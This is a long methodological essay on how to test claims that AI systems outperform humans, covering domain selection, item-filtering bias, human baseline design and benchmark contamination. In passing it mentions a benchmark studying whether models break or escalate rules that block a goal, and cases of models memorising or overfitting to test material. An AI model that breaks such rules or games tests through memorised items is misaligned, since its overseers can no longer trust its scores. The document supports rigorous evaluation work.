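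The domains a tester excludes matter at least as much as those included. If a tester excludes everything that requires hands or physical presence, the test covers only desk work, and the claim should be limited to desk work. OpenAI's GDPval, for example, uses tasks based on real work products such as project documents and data analyses (Riemer and Peter, 2026, *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*).

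An occupational list also misses everything people do without pay, such as bringing up their own children or settling a quarrel between friends. So it suits OpenAI's charter definition, "most economically valuable work", much better than a claim about intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues make this distinction. Their score measures cognitive abilities, leaves out specialised economic know-how, and doesn't directly predict which jobs a machine could take over.

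### All computable environments

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid human lists altogether. Their measure scores an agent, written π, by how well it does in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

An environment is anything that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. Examples include a simulated stock market and a game of noughts and crosses against a fixed opponent. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.

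The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. The weights can't all be equal because there are infinitely many environments, and the sum would be infinite. Favouring simple environments is a form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits.

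The measure is extremely broad. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, write that it covers environments that change over time and tasks that require cooperation. The theory describes an agent, AIXI, that achieves the highest possible score, though no computer could run it exactly.

Nobody can compute the score either. To find K(μ), a tester would have to find the shortest program that produces the environment. Trying programs in order of length doesn't work, because some of them run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all of those. Even with every value of K, the tester would still need results from infinitely many environments.

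A tester could approximate the measure by generating short programs at random and running the agent in those that respond within a time limit. But a program's length depends on the programming language. In theory, the lengths in two languages never differ by more than a fixed number of bits, but in practice that difference can reorder the simplest environments, which carry most of the measure's weight.

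Most of those simple environments also interest no one. Diagnosing a patient involves a very complex environment, so it would get almost no weight. Genewein and colleagues suggest one could limit the measure to tasks of present and future human interest, or give such tasks more weight. Either way, somebody has to decide what interests people, so the measure would again depend on a list chosen by humans, which it was supposed to avoid. A strict limit would also invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal.

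AIXI also doesn't correspond directly to the systems that companies release, because it is a learning algorithm. Genewein and colleagues say its proper counterpart is a language model's architecture together with its training method, judged over a lifetime of learning. A trained model is only one product of that process. The researchers use the measure as a theoretical guide and not literally, which seems right. One practical lesson for testers is that a broad list should include some tasks that nobody chose for their familiarity.

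### What each list leaves out

| Basis of the list | Bodily skill | Creativity | Abilities humans lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHC theory (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Excluded: no motor skills or touch | Partly, as fluency in producing ideas | Mostly absent, though image and video generation count |
| Cognitive science (Burnell and colleagues) | Motor control included, touch and smell not in detail | No separate faculty | Mostly absent, though reading text directly as data counts |
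| Occupations | Included, unless the tester removes manual work | Included where somebody pays for it | Count only if they help with the work |
| Legg–Hutter measure | Only in simulation | Counts only if it earns reward | Included |

Burnell and colleagues left creativity out because researchers disagree about how to define and measure it. A common view is that creative work must be both new and good, but judgements of what is good are subjective, especially for something with entirely new features. This is a fair reason to leave creativity out, and their list does include some of the abilities behind it, such as generating many different ideas. But a system could outperform people on all ten faculties without anyone having shown that it writes better novels.

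The registration should exclude abilities that humans lack from the comparison. Some AI systems, for example, perceive their surroundings with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. Counting this as a win for AI would be like concluding that bats are more intelligent than humans because they are better at echolocation. Such abilities should still be reported separately, since they may matter a great deal for what a system can do.

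### How the choice of items biases the result

Even with a fixed and sensible list of domains, a tester can decide the outcome by choosing the questions. Suppose that a model and an expert each answer 800 of the same 1,000 questions correctly, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If the tester removes every question the model got right, 200 remain. The expert gets about 160 of those right and wins by about 80% to 0%. If the tester instead keeps only the questions the expert got right, the expert wins by 100% to about 80%.

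Humanity's Last Exam used a filter of the first kind. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and nearly 1,000 contributing experts built this benchmark of 2,500 questions (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026). They wanted a harder test because language models were already scoring above 90% on popular benchmarks. The organisers tried each question on leading models and rejected it if a model answered correctly, according to SciTechDaily's *Don’t Panic Yet* (2026) and Riemer and Peter.

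The first scores were therefore bound to be low. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7% and its o1 model scored 8%. These results showed that the filter had worked, but not how the models compared with people across the subjects covered. By February 2026, newer models had reached roughly 40–50%, according to SciTechDaily. Riemer and Peter attribute the rise to developers optimising for the test. Some of it may be a real gain in knowledge, and a small part could be luck, because a model that happened to miss a question during filtering may get it right the next time.

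The same exam is also biased against people, at least when a model is compared with one person. It asks for a translation of ancient Palmyrene script and for the number of tendons that a bone in a hummingbird supports, and hardly anyone knows about both. A model that scored 45% might beat every individual on the whole exam and still lose to a specialist in each subject. Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions, so a system that is strong in mathematics has an advantage. The exam is also limited to questions with a single answer that a marker can check. The paper "Humanity's Last Exam" acknowledges that a high score would not by itself suggest AGI or the ability to do research independently.

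ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, used the opposite filter. Its designers tried the puzzles on people and kept those that people could solve. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that people with no prior training can solve every task in the set. That doesn't mean a typical person would solve them all. If only two people in ten can solve a puzzle, it is still solvable, but a machine that solves it does better than the other eight.

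*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind released in November, used a milder filter. It selected starting questions that were easy to explain, easy for people to solve, and surprising for a leading model to fail. The exam has 544 prompts in families of four. The top five models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on a measure that requires them to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and all four prompts in a family.

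That is good evidence that the models are unreliable on these questions. It's weaker evidence about everyday tasks in general, because more than half of the prompts include pictures, and errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. The exam may also become more biased over time. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that a companion contest invites the public to submit everyday questions that current models get wrong, and that winning entries should help shape later versions.

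These filters are useful for leaving room for improvement at the top of the scale or finding weak spots at the bottom, but they make the score misleading as a comparison between machines and people. For that comparison, the tester should select items by a rule that doesn't depend on how either side performed. If some filtering is unavoidable, the tester should keep the rejected items and also report results on the unfiltered pool.

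### Do human categories fit machines?

Riemer and Peter object to giving human tests to machines at all. They argue that when a student passes the bar exam, we can reasonably expect a competent lawyer, because the understanding a person needs to pass carries over to the job. A language model's pass shows only that it can produce correct-looking answers to legal questions. It may not be able to calm a nervous client or use judgement in an ambiguous case. They call it a category error to infer from a high score that a machine has become more like a human.

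zxsimon, who built such a test, has similar doubts. People and language models look alike if we consider only what goes in and what comes out, but the resemblance breaks down when we look inside. There is also the question of effort. A model's score depends on how well the prompt brings out its ability, so a poor result may reflect the wording as much as the model.

Part of the objection doesn't apply to the across-the-board claim, which doesn't require a machine to resemble a human. Burnell and colleagues test what a system can accomplish, not how. They measure memory, for example, by how well a system keeps track of information, whether or not it has anything like human short-term and long-term memory. If people care about planning, we can compare a machine with them at planning, even if no separate part of the machine does it.

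The point about the bar exam is much stronger, because it concerns what a tester can infer from a sample of questions. CHC theory groups abilities together when people who are strong in one tend to be strong in the others, so a short test can stand in for a whole domain when the test-taker is human. Testers can't assume that the same abilities go together in machines. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories, which would be bizarre for a well-educated adult. If a model's abilities can differ that much between domains, they may also differ within one, and a model that drafts excellent leases may be poor at spotting a bad clause in somebody else's.

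A tester can keep the human categories but should sample each domain more densely than a psychologist would, and include skills that people who pass the test nearly always have. Until researchers have tested enough models to learn which abilities go together in them, the verdict should not extend far beyond the tasks tested. For example, a test of drafting 40 commercial leases can support the claim that a model beat the median lawyer at drafting those leases, but not at law in general.

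## Measure the human side of the comparison

Showing that a model beats the median lawyer at drafting leases requires a second experiment, with lawyers, to measure how well the median lawyer does. The human experiment often gets much less care than the test of the model. *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations* (Wei et al., 2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that their methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support firm claims about whether models or people do better. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) draws on that work to warn that samples are often so small that the human figure is mostly noise, that testers shorten the test for people to save money, and that developers claim a model scored "above human average" without defining the humans.

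Some developers report no human scores. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined three developers' safety reports from spring 2025. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on chemistry and biology tests only with those of other Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was as good as a human expert. Reed and colleagues then added expert scores from other publications. Gemini was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, which is much more worrying than an improvement over earlier Gemini models.

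### Choosing and recruiting people

Testers have to turn the reference population in the claim into a rule about who may take part. *AwarenessBench* (2026) recruited three separate groups: high-school students, current PhD students, and IT engineers with at least a bachelor's degree. Separate groups are better than one mixed group of "humans" because a model may well beat the students and lose to the engineers. *GAIN* (2026), which tests whether models follow, break or escalate a rule that gets in the way of a goal, accepted only people aged 23 or older with work experience.

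How testers find these people matters as much as the eligibility rule. *PICon* (2026), a test of whether AI characters give consistent answers under questioning, used snowball sampling, where participants recruit people they know, and ended up with a mostly Korean sample. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates how long a task models can manage without writing out their reasoning, recruited through its researchers' professional networks. Both methods find cooperative people cheaply, but neither sample represents adults in general. To test a claim about the median adult, the tester needs a random sample from a population register, or at least quotas for traits such as age and education.

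Screening should remove people who aren't trying. GAIN included dummy scenarios that told workers exactly which answer to select, so anyone who chose another had not read the question. The tester should decide on such checks in advance and never remove someone for a low score alone, since that would raise the baseline by limiting the sample to adults who are good at the task.

### How many people

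The smaller the lead a tester wants to detect, the more people the test needs. Suppose people's scores in a domain have a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two-thirds of them fall within 10 points of the mean. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true five-point lead over the human mean from no lead, the tester needs just over 30 people, even if the model's score is known exactly. A comparison with the median needs about 50, because the median varies more from sample to sample than the mean does. With 12 people, the size of each AwarenessBench group, the tester could reliably detect only leads of at least eight or nine points.

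That calculation belongs in the registration, before recruitment starts. PICon instead recruited in waves, from 20 people up to 63, until the human statistics stopped changing. It compared each cumulative sample with the one before, but 53 of the final 63 people were in both of the last two samples, so only a drastic change could have shown up. Stable figures also don't make a sample representative. If every wave consists of friends of people in the previous one, the average can settle on the wrong number.

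A test can collect many human answers in total but only a few per question. *RAIL* (2026), a test of how well models understand sound, recruited 24 adults and gave each of them 100 questions from a set of 640. That comes to 2,400 answers but only two to five per question. These answers can yield a reasonable overall average, but they can't directly show what percentage of people a model outperforms, because nobody took the whole test. Burnell and colleagues suggest scoring with item-response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. If the sets of questions overlap enough, testers can use these models to place people who answered different questions on a single scale.

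### Instructions, tools, time and pay

GAIN gave people and models the same instructions and changed only the answer format. The models produced structured text, while the people pressed buttons marked "comply", "deviate" or "escalate". This is a sensible exception to the rule of identical conditions, because making people write structured text would test the wrong skill.

The tester also has to say which aids people may use. AwarenessBench allowed pen and paper, calculators and electronic dictionaries, but banned search engines and chatbots. Its instructions warned participants that the test could take up to five hours and recommended a break every 60 to 90 minutes. Models don't get tired in the fourth hour, so without breaks the tester would partly be measuring stamina. (What tools the model may use is a separate decision about the system under test.)

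An unmotivated person produces a low baseline, which makes the model look better than it is. McCaslin and colleagues compare this with testing a model using a poor prompt. Good pay and a bonus for correct answers help, though people will respond to the exact terms of the bonus. For difficult work, motivation may not be enough. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models choose AI experiments and interpret the results. They paid each of their 24 human experts to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. That seems fair, because a model has already been trained on much of the literature.

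### Score both sides alike, and report the spread

RAIL's scoring is a good example to copy. RAIL calculated the models' scores on the same 640 questions, out of roughly 6,000, that people had answered, and averaged the human and model scores in the same way.

Small differences between the human and AI test formats can shift a model's score by more than the lead in dispute, turning a loss to the experts into a win. Reed and colleagues disclosed one such difference in their Gemini comparison. On a virology test, the experts had to identify every correct option, while the model only had to pick one. When the test's makers gave OpenAI's o3 model the harder version, it scored 44%, compared with 59% on the easier one.

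The number of attempts has to match too. TasteVal takes the best of two or more expert attempts on each task as its human baseline but averages each model over six runs, which favours the humans. The best model, Opus 5.5, still came out ahead by reaching comparable scores with less than half the computing that the experts used for experiments. The same lead would have been weak evidence if the model's best run had been compared with the average expert.

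The mean human score doesn't show how many people the system beats. Suppose people average 60 in two domains and the system scores 70 in both. In the first domain, everyone scores between 55 and 65, so the system beats them all. In the second, half the people score 20 and half score 100, so it beats only half. The report should give the full distribution of human scores, or at least the quartiles and the top and bottom tenths.

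### What a report should disclose

STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues developed with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, turns much of this into a checklist. They wrote it for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, but its section on human baselines works for any subject. Each item has a minimum requirement and a stricter one for full credit:

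- **Sample.** The report must give the number of participants and their qualifications. For full credit, it also explains how the evaluators recruited them and whether that could have biased the sample.
- **Scores.** It must give suitable summary statistics. Full credit requires a measure of uncertainty, a reason for choosing those statistics, and any differences between the human test and the AI test.
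- **Conditions.** It must state how much time people had and what resources they could use. Full credit requires an account of how the evaluators motivated them and how long they spent on a typical question.
- **No baseline.** It must explain why there isn't one and offer some other way to interpret the score, such as thresholds set by a panel of experts.

STREAM assesses how well a report describes an evaluation, so a developer could get full credit for honestly describing a terrible baseline. The last item also needs care, because a panel's threshold may help a regulator decide whether a model is dangerous but can't show that the model outperforms people nobody tested. A domain with only such a threshold is therefore still untested for the across-the-board claim.

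Poor reporting is also common outside human baselines. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results on 635 benchmarks and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the results.

### The ARC-AGI-3 human study

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games, called environments, each with several levels. Players get no instructions and have to work out the controls, rules and goal. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 458 members of the public took part in the human study. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports 486 people and 2,893 attempts across 414 candidate environments, and neither source explains why the number of participants differs.

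Participants came to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. They earned $115–140, plus $5 for each environment they solved. Each person had one attempt at each environment, which they had not seen before, but they could restart the current level. Staff prompted them to finish after 20 minutes on an environment and stopped them after 30. Participants received the same information as the models, and nobody mentioned AI testing to them.

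This baseline is better than most. The participants were physically present, which made it hard to consult a chatbot, and the games were new to them, as they were supposed to be to the models. ARC Prize also published step-by-step recordings of 342 plays, so others can check its figures. The sample's main weakness is that it wasn't representative. ARC Prize did not control for demographics, and people who can attend a daytime or evening session in San Francisco for about $130 may differ from adults elsewhere.

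ARC Prize's headline finding, that humans can solve 100% of the environments, means that at least two people solved each one, usually out of about ten who tried. As with ARC-AGI-2, the designers kept only what people could solve, which guaranteed the 100%. Even without that selection, a group would easily meet this standard. If every player had a 42% chance of solving any given environment, at least two out of ten would solve it about 96% of the time.

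That 42% is close to the observed rate in ARC Prize's table for the 25 public environments, where players fully solved the environment in 145 of 342 plays, or 42.4%. One environment, lp85, accounts for 54 of the plays but only 15 of the solutions. Giving each environment equal weight raises the average to 45%.

| Environment | Plays | Full solutions | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 100% |
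| cd82 | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 14% |

The share of players who finish a game doesn't show how far the others got. Only two of 14 players finished all nine levels of bp35, but another four completed eight and three completed seven. In sp80, which has six levels, two of 12 players finished, one completed five, and most of the rest stopped at two or fewer. The solve rates are similar, even though players who didn't finish usually got much further in bp35.

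Some players probably failed because they chose to move on to another game. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, far less than the 20 minutes allowed. Players had 90 minutes and earned a $5 bonus per solution, so it made sense to abandon a hard game and try an easier one. Counting these choices as failures makes people look worse than they are. ARC Prize excluded people who rushed through environments with little effort and attributed their behaviour to a misunderstanding of the bonus, but they may have understood it correctly. The paper also counts a session as an attempt only if the player took more than 30 actions, which leaves out the quickest quitters and makes people look better than they are. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

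OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses the recordings to estimate that the average tester scored 48% on the public set. The score uses the benchmark's own scale, RHAE, which gives partial credit for completed levels and deducts for extra actions. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure because its models were scoring below 40% at the time, but the estimate is plausible alongside a solve rate of 42–45%. For a claim about average adults, the score an AI system has to beat on these 25 environments is therefore much nearer 48% than 100%. It may be lower still on the private environments, which ARC Prize describes as significantly harder for both people and AI.

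### From the second-best player to the median

RHAE compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with a human baseline. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player on each level as the baseline, then switched to the median, citing luck as the main reason. In at least one game, a player's early guess could rule out the shortest solution, so one lucky player could set a baseline that reasoning alone would not reach.

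The new median covers only the people who completed the level. Suppose ten people try a level and seven complete it, in 20, 24, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 90 actions. The old baseline is 24 actions and the new one is 40. A system that takes 40 actions would score 36% under the old rule and 100% under the new one, because the score is the square of the ratio of baseline actions to the system's actions.

But the typical person who tried did worse than 40 actions. If the three who never finished rank below everyone who did, the median for the whole group is between 50 and 60 actions. A system that takes 55 actions matches that median but scores only 53%.

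The difference is greatest on the hardest levels. ARC Prize takes the third-best player when four or five people finish a level. By the same rule, it takes the second-best when two or three finish, as it did before the change. Only two of 14 people finished the last level of bp35, so the "median" there is the slower of those two. Late levels also count for more in the score. When fewer than half the players finish a level, the typical player didn't finish and so has no action count. A system that finishes has therefore beaten the typical player, however many actions it took.

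ARC Prize's baseline is a legitimate standard, but it represents the people who succeed at each level, so the group changes from level to level. According to ARC Prize, switching to this baseline and raising the cap on each level's score together increased human and AI scores by only about half a percentage point.

### Expert baselines

The human score on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, depends heavily on which experts take the test. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% of the questions correctly (Rein et al., 2023). People with similar training in other fields got only 34%, even though they could use the web and spent more than half an hour on a typical question. Guessing would give 25%.

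The 65% comes from specialists who each answered questions in their own field. As with Humanity's Last Exam, a model could therefore score below 65% and still beat every individual on the whole test.

The expert score also depends on which questions the tester keeps and what counts as a mistake. Excluding errors that the experts later recognised as clear mistakes raises their score from 65% to 74%. On GPQA Diamond, a smaller set that favours questions the experts got right and most non-experts got wrong, the original experts scored about 81%. OpenAI later gave the Diamond questions to a new group of people with PhDs, who scored about 70%. One would expect this drop, because the questions were chosen partly for the first group's success on them. A model that scored 75% on Diamond would outscore the second group but not the first.

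METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long people take to complete tasks rather than how accurate they are. It uses these times to calculate a system's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the system completes at a stated success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people attempt the tasks as quickly as possible, usually with the same instructions as the AI. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If two people succeed in two hours and eight hours, the result is four hours.

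Measuring human performance on every task is impractical because people take too long. As of January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Human data is scarcest for the longest tasks, which matter most for judging the strongest models.

METR thinks its measured times probably overstate how long an expert would need, because its participants knew less about each task than somebody who does such work every day. Using only successful attempts tends to make the times too low, since it leaves out people who ran out of time or gave up. In Think Fast, which also times only correct attempts, people succeeded in 495 of 733 attempts, so about a third of the attempts were left out of the human times.

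The human and AI results also differ in reliability. METR (2026) typically gives a model eight attempts at each task and records how often it succeeds. METR takes its human times, however, only from successful attempts. A 50% time horizon of eight hours therefore compares a model that fails half the time with people who all succeeded. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes comparing models with the rate at which people succeed on tasks of each length. METR has given those human success rates little emphasis because its participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks.

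*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* tried assuming that well-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks. Under that assumption, Claude 4.5 Opus matched human reliability only on tasks of up to 35.9 minutes. The estimated date for AI reaching human level moved less, from early to late 2026. Paying a few dozen programmers better could therefore completely change the verdict on a particular model without changing the forecast much.

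### The best person, a team, or a person with AI

A claim about the best human is harder to test than a claim about the average human, because testing more people makes the estimate of the average more precise but keeps raising the maximum. The table is based on an assumed bell curve of scores with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

| People tested | Margin of error on the mean (95%) | Expected best score |
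|---|---|---|
| 12 | ±5.7 | 66 |
| 100 | ±2.0 | 75 |
| 1,000 | ±0.6 | 82 |
| 10,000 | ±0.2 | 89 |

A model that scored 78 would probably beat everyone in a sample of 100 and lose to somebody in a sample of 1,000. Even a sample of 458 people, the number in ARC Prize's study, would have only a 37% chance of including anyone from the top one in a thousand. The tester would need about 3,000 people for a 95% chance. The top scorer was also probably lucky and would tend to score lower on a second test, even though better people exist outside the sample.

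TasteVal has this problem on a small scale, because its baseline was the best expert attempt on each task. Its 24 experts covered eight tasks, an average of three per task. If expert scores follow a bell curve, the expected best score is almost half a standard deviation higher with four experts than with two, even though the experts are no better. "Exceeds our expert baseline" therefore means the model beat the best of a few well-qualified researchers, which is impressive but well short of beating the best researcher in the field.

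Good experts are expensive. Jaffe and Sherburn put the average cost at $9,123 for a human run, including salary and computing, and $282 for an Opus 5.5 run. If each expert made one attempt, the human runs cost about $219,000 in total for eight tasks.

Testing teams takes more people than testing individuals, because each team produces only one result. Thirty results from teams of five require 150 people. The tester also has to decide whether the members already know one another and how they divide the work, since a group of strangers may do worse than its best member alone. Showing that a model outperforms engineering firms requires a sample of firms, even if the model has already beaten 30 individual engineers.

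The last alternative is to test people working with AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) collected answers from 424 paid online participants who could use the internet and AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone. Many people now work this way, but their results can't serve as the baseline for unaided human ability. The results also change with every new model, so the tester has to record which AI tools people used and when.

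Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, object to the field's focus on whether AI alone can outperform people. To isolate what people contribute, the tester needs three groups: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. Comparing the last two would show whether people still add anything. If people with the model do best, replacing them with the model would make the work worse, even if the model alone beat every unaided person.

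## Keep test material out of training and check that the test is sound

The people in ARC Prize's study had never seen the games they played. If a model has trained on those games, comparing it with those people doesn't show whether the model or people are better at unfamiliar games. Contamination occurs when a system's training data includes test items, their answers or close copies, which inflates the system's score. Mistakes in the test, such as wrong answer keys, can also make scores misleading. Testers have to deal with both problems together, because keeping a test secret protects it from contamination but also stops outsiders from finding its mistakes.

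### From copied answers to practice on similar questions

The most direct form of contamination is training on a test item together with its answer. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, is vulnerable to this because the tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects whose past bugs and fixes anyone can read online. In each task, a model gets a description of a bug or missing feature and has to change the code, and hidden tests check the result. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5.2 was given only a fragment of one task description and named the exact function that the original programmers had changed and the condition they had added.

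Paraphrased test questions are harder to spot in training data than exact copies. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) used a language model to reword school mathematics questions while keeping every number and the final answer. A model trained on the reworded questions could learn the answers to the originals without seeing their text.

Models can also learn about a test item from discussion of it. One SWE-bench Verified task concerns Django, a toolkit for building websites. The hidden tests require a new parameter, "edit_only", which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that this parameter might have been introduced around Django 4.1, which was correct. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model knew Django's release notes.

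The last form doesn't require any test items. A developer can ask a model to invent and solve puzzles like the public examples, check the solutions automatically, train the model on the successful reasoning, and repeat. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that this can produce millions of puzzles, enough to cover most of what a similar private test could contain. Suppose each puzzle in a test combines three rules out of 50. A million random practice puzzles would cover each of the 19,600 possible combinations about 51 times on average. The model would then have practiced the rule combinations in the private puzzles, even if it had never seen the puzzles themselves.

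Such practice undermines a claim about intelligence in Chollet's sense more than a claim about performance. If a model drafts better leases than lawyers because it has practised on millions of invented ones, the claim that it outperforms them at this task is still true.

### Gemini 3 and the ARC-AGI colours

People see the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 as coloured grids, but models receive them as grids of numbers. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model wrote in its reasoning, "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC-AGI assigns those colours to 3 and 6, yet *ARC Prize 2025* reports that the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor its colours. A lucky guess is unlikely, because even someone who knew the ten colours would match both numbers by chance only one time in 90.

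This is strong evidence that Gemini was trained on ARC-AGI material, which could include the public puzzles or code for displaying them. It doesn't show that its training data included any private puzzles. ARC Prize believes leading models have overfitted to both versions of the test, meaning they do better on these puzzles than their general ability would justify. But it couldn't tell whether this was accidental or deliberate, or measure how much the overfitting raised scores.

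The public puzzles are there to teach people and systems the format, so training on them is allowed. But the private puzzles were too similar to the public ones. The winners of the 2025 competition relied heavily on synthetic puzzles. They also let their model keep training during the test, so we can't tell from their 24% score on the private ARC-AGI-2 set how much the synthetic puzzles contributed.

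### Defences and how they fail

The basic defence is to withhold the test set. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, has a public leaderboard but keeps its scored questions private and publishes only examples that it doesn't use for scoring. This stops the questions from spreading across the web, but it can't prevent training on similar ones. Withholding the questions also makes the results harder for outsiders to reproduce.

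A private test set becomes less private when testers use it on commercial models, because many of these run only on their developers' servers and testers have to send the questions there. ARC Prize therefore has two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each for ARC-AGI-2, a semi-private set for intermediate scores and a fully private one for final scoring and verification. *ARC Prize 2025* acknowledges that the semi-private puzzles have been sent to commercial developers' servers and might have leaked. A developer can promise not to keep the questions or train on them, but outsiders can rarely check whether it has kept that promise.

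Testers can instead write questions after a model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. For First Proof, 11 mathematicians released ten unpublished research problems and kept the solutions encrypted until 13 February 2026. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the organisers found that AI systems confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two held up under expert review. OpenAI made its own attempt with help from human experts. It first thought that at least five of its proofs were probably correct and later raised this to six, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in one of the six.

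New questions protect a test only until somebody publishes the answers, and they may still resemble older questions. A small set of questions also gives an imprecise score. A system that solves two problems out of ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

Unsolved problems have no known answers that could leak into training data. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, so the test doesn't need an answer key. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems. Training data may still include useful partial results. The test also can't compare models fairly with mathematicians, because it only includes problems they haven't solved, which sets their score at zero.

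Another defence is to write a parallel test, with new questions of the same kind and difficulty as the old ones. If the writers change only the names and numbers, a model that memorised the method will still have an advantage, but if they change more, the new test may be harder than the old one.

A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that test makers put in every file containing test questions. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete the files that contain it. OpenAI recommends following this practice strictly and password-protecting published test sets. But canaries don't work if somebody copies a question without the string, or if a developer doesn't filter for it.

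After the Gemini finding, ARC Prize concluded that private test sets need to differ in kind from anything public. This is the best defence against dense synthetic training, and the foundation applied it to the games in ARC-AGI-3. But the private games are also harder for people, so a drop from public to private scores could reflect difficulty as well as unfamiliarity. The tester therefore needs a human baseline on the private set.

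All these defences depend on who holds the questions. Burnell and colleagues recommend independent oversight, but this can be hard to arrange when tests are expensive. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems developed by the research nonprofit Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* discloses that OpenAI has exclusive access to a subset of the problems. According to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied, OpenAI verbally agreed not to train on them, and Epoch AI withheld some problems from it. Comparing OpenAI's scores on the problems it had and the ones it didn't would help check whether it kept that agreement.

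### Detecting contamination afterwards

When testers can search a model's training data, they can look for text from the test. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) takes 50-character stretches of a question, moving forward one word at a time, and searches for each in a huge collection of internet text. A question counts as clean if fewer than 20% of its stretches appear there, suspicious from 20% up to 80%, and dirty at 80% or more. For example, a question with 34 of its 40 stretches in the collection has 85% overlap and counts as dirty.

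This method finds copies but misses paraphrases and synthetic practice material. It can raise false alarms, for example when a question quotes a famous passage. For question-and-answer tests, *Infini-gram mini* searches for the question but not the answer, which may be as short as a number. A question labeled "dirty" may therefore have appeared online without its answer.

Another approach is to hide part of a test item and ask the model to fill it in. OpenAI automated a version of this for SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 was given the details of each task, including the original fix, and questioned three models for up to 15 turns. A judge model rated how much task-specific information the three models revealed. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself.

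All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash gave a task's description and fix from its identification number alone, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. This is convincing evidence of exposure, since a model that had worked out the solution itself would be unlikely to write the same comment. But OpenAI published only examples and didn't report what share of the tasks each model could reproduce. A model may also have benefited from seeing an item in training even if it can't reproduce it.

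Testers can also compare a model's scores on questions published before and after its training cutoff. Suppose the model scores 80% on the earlier questions and 65% on the later ones. The later questions might be harder, so the tester also needs a second model whose training data could include both sets. If the second model's score drops from 82% to 78%, about four points of the first model's drop probably come from difficulty. The other 11 points suggest contamination, but they could also come from changes in subject matter that affect the two models differently.

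Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data by examining how the model responds to it. In a simple version, the tester measures the probability the model assigns to each word. If the model predicts the text unusually well, the text may have been in the training data. This method requires access to the model's probabilities, and the model may also predict a text well just because the text is conventional.

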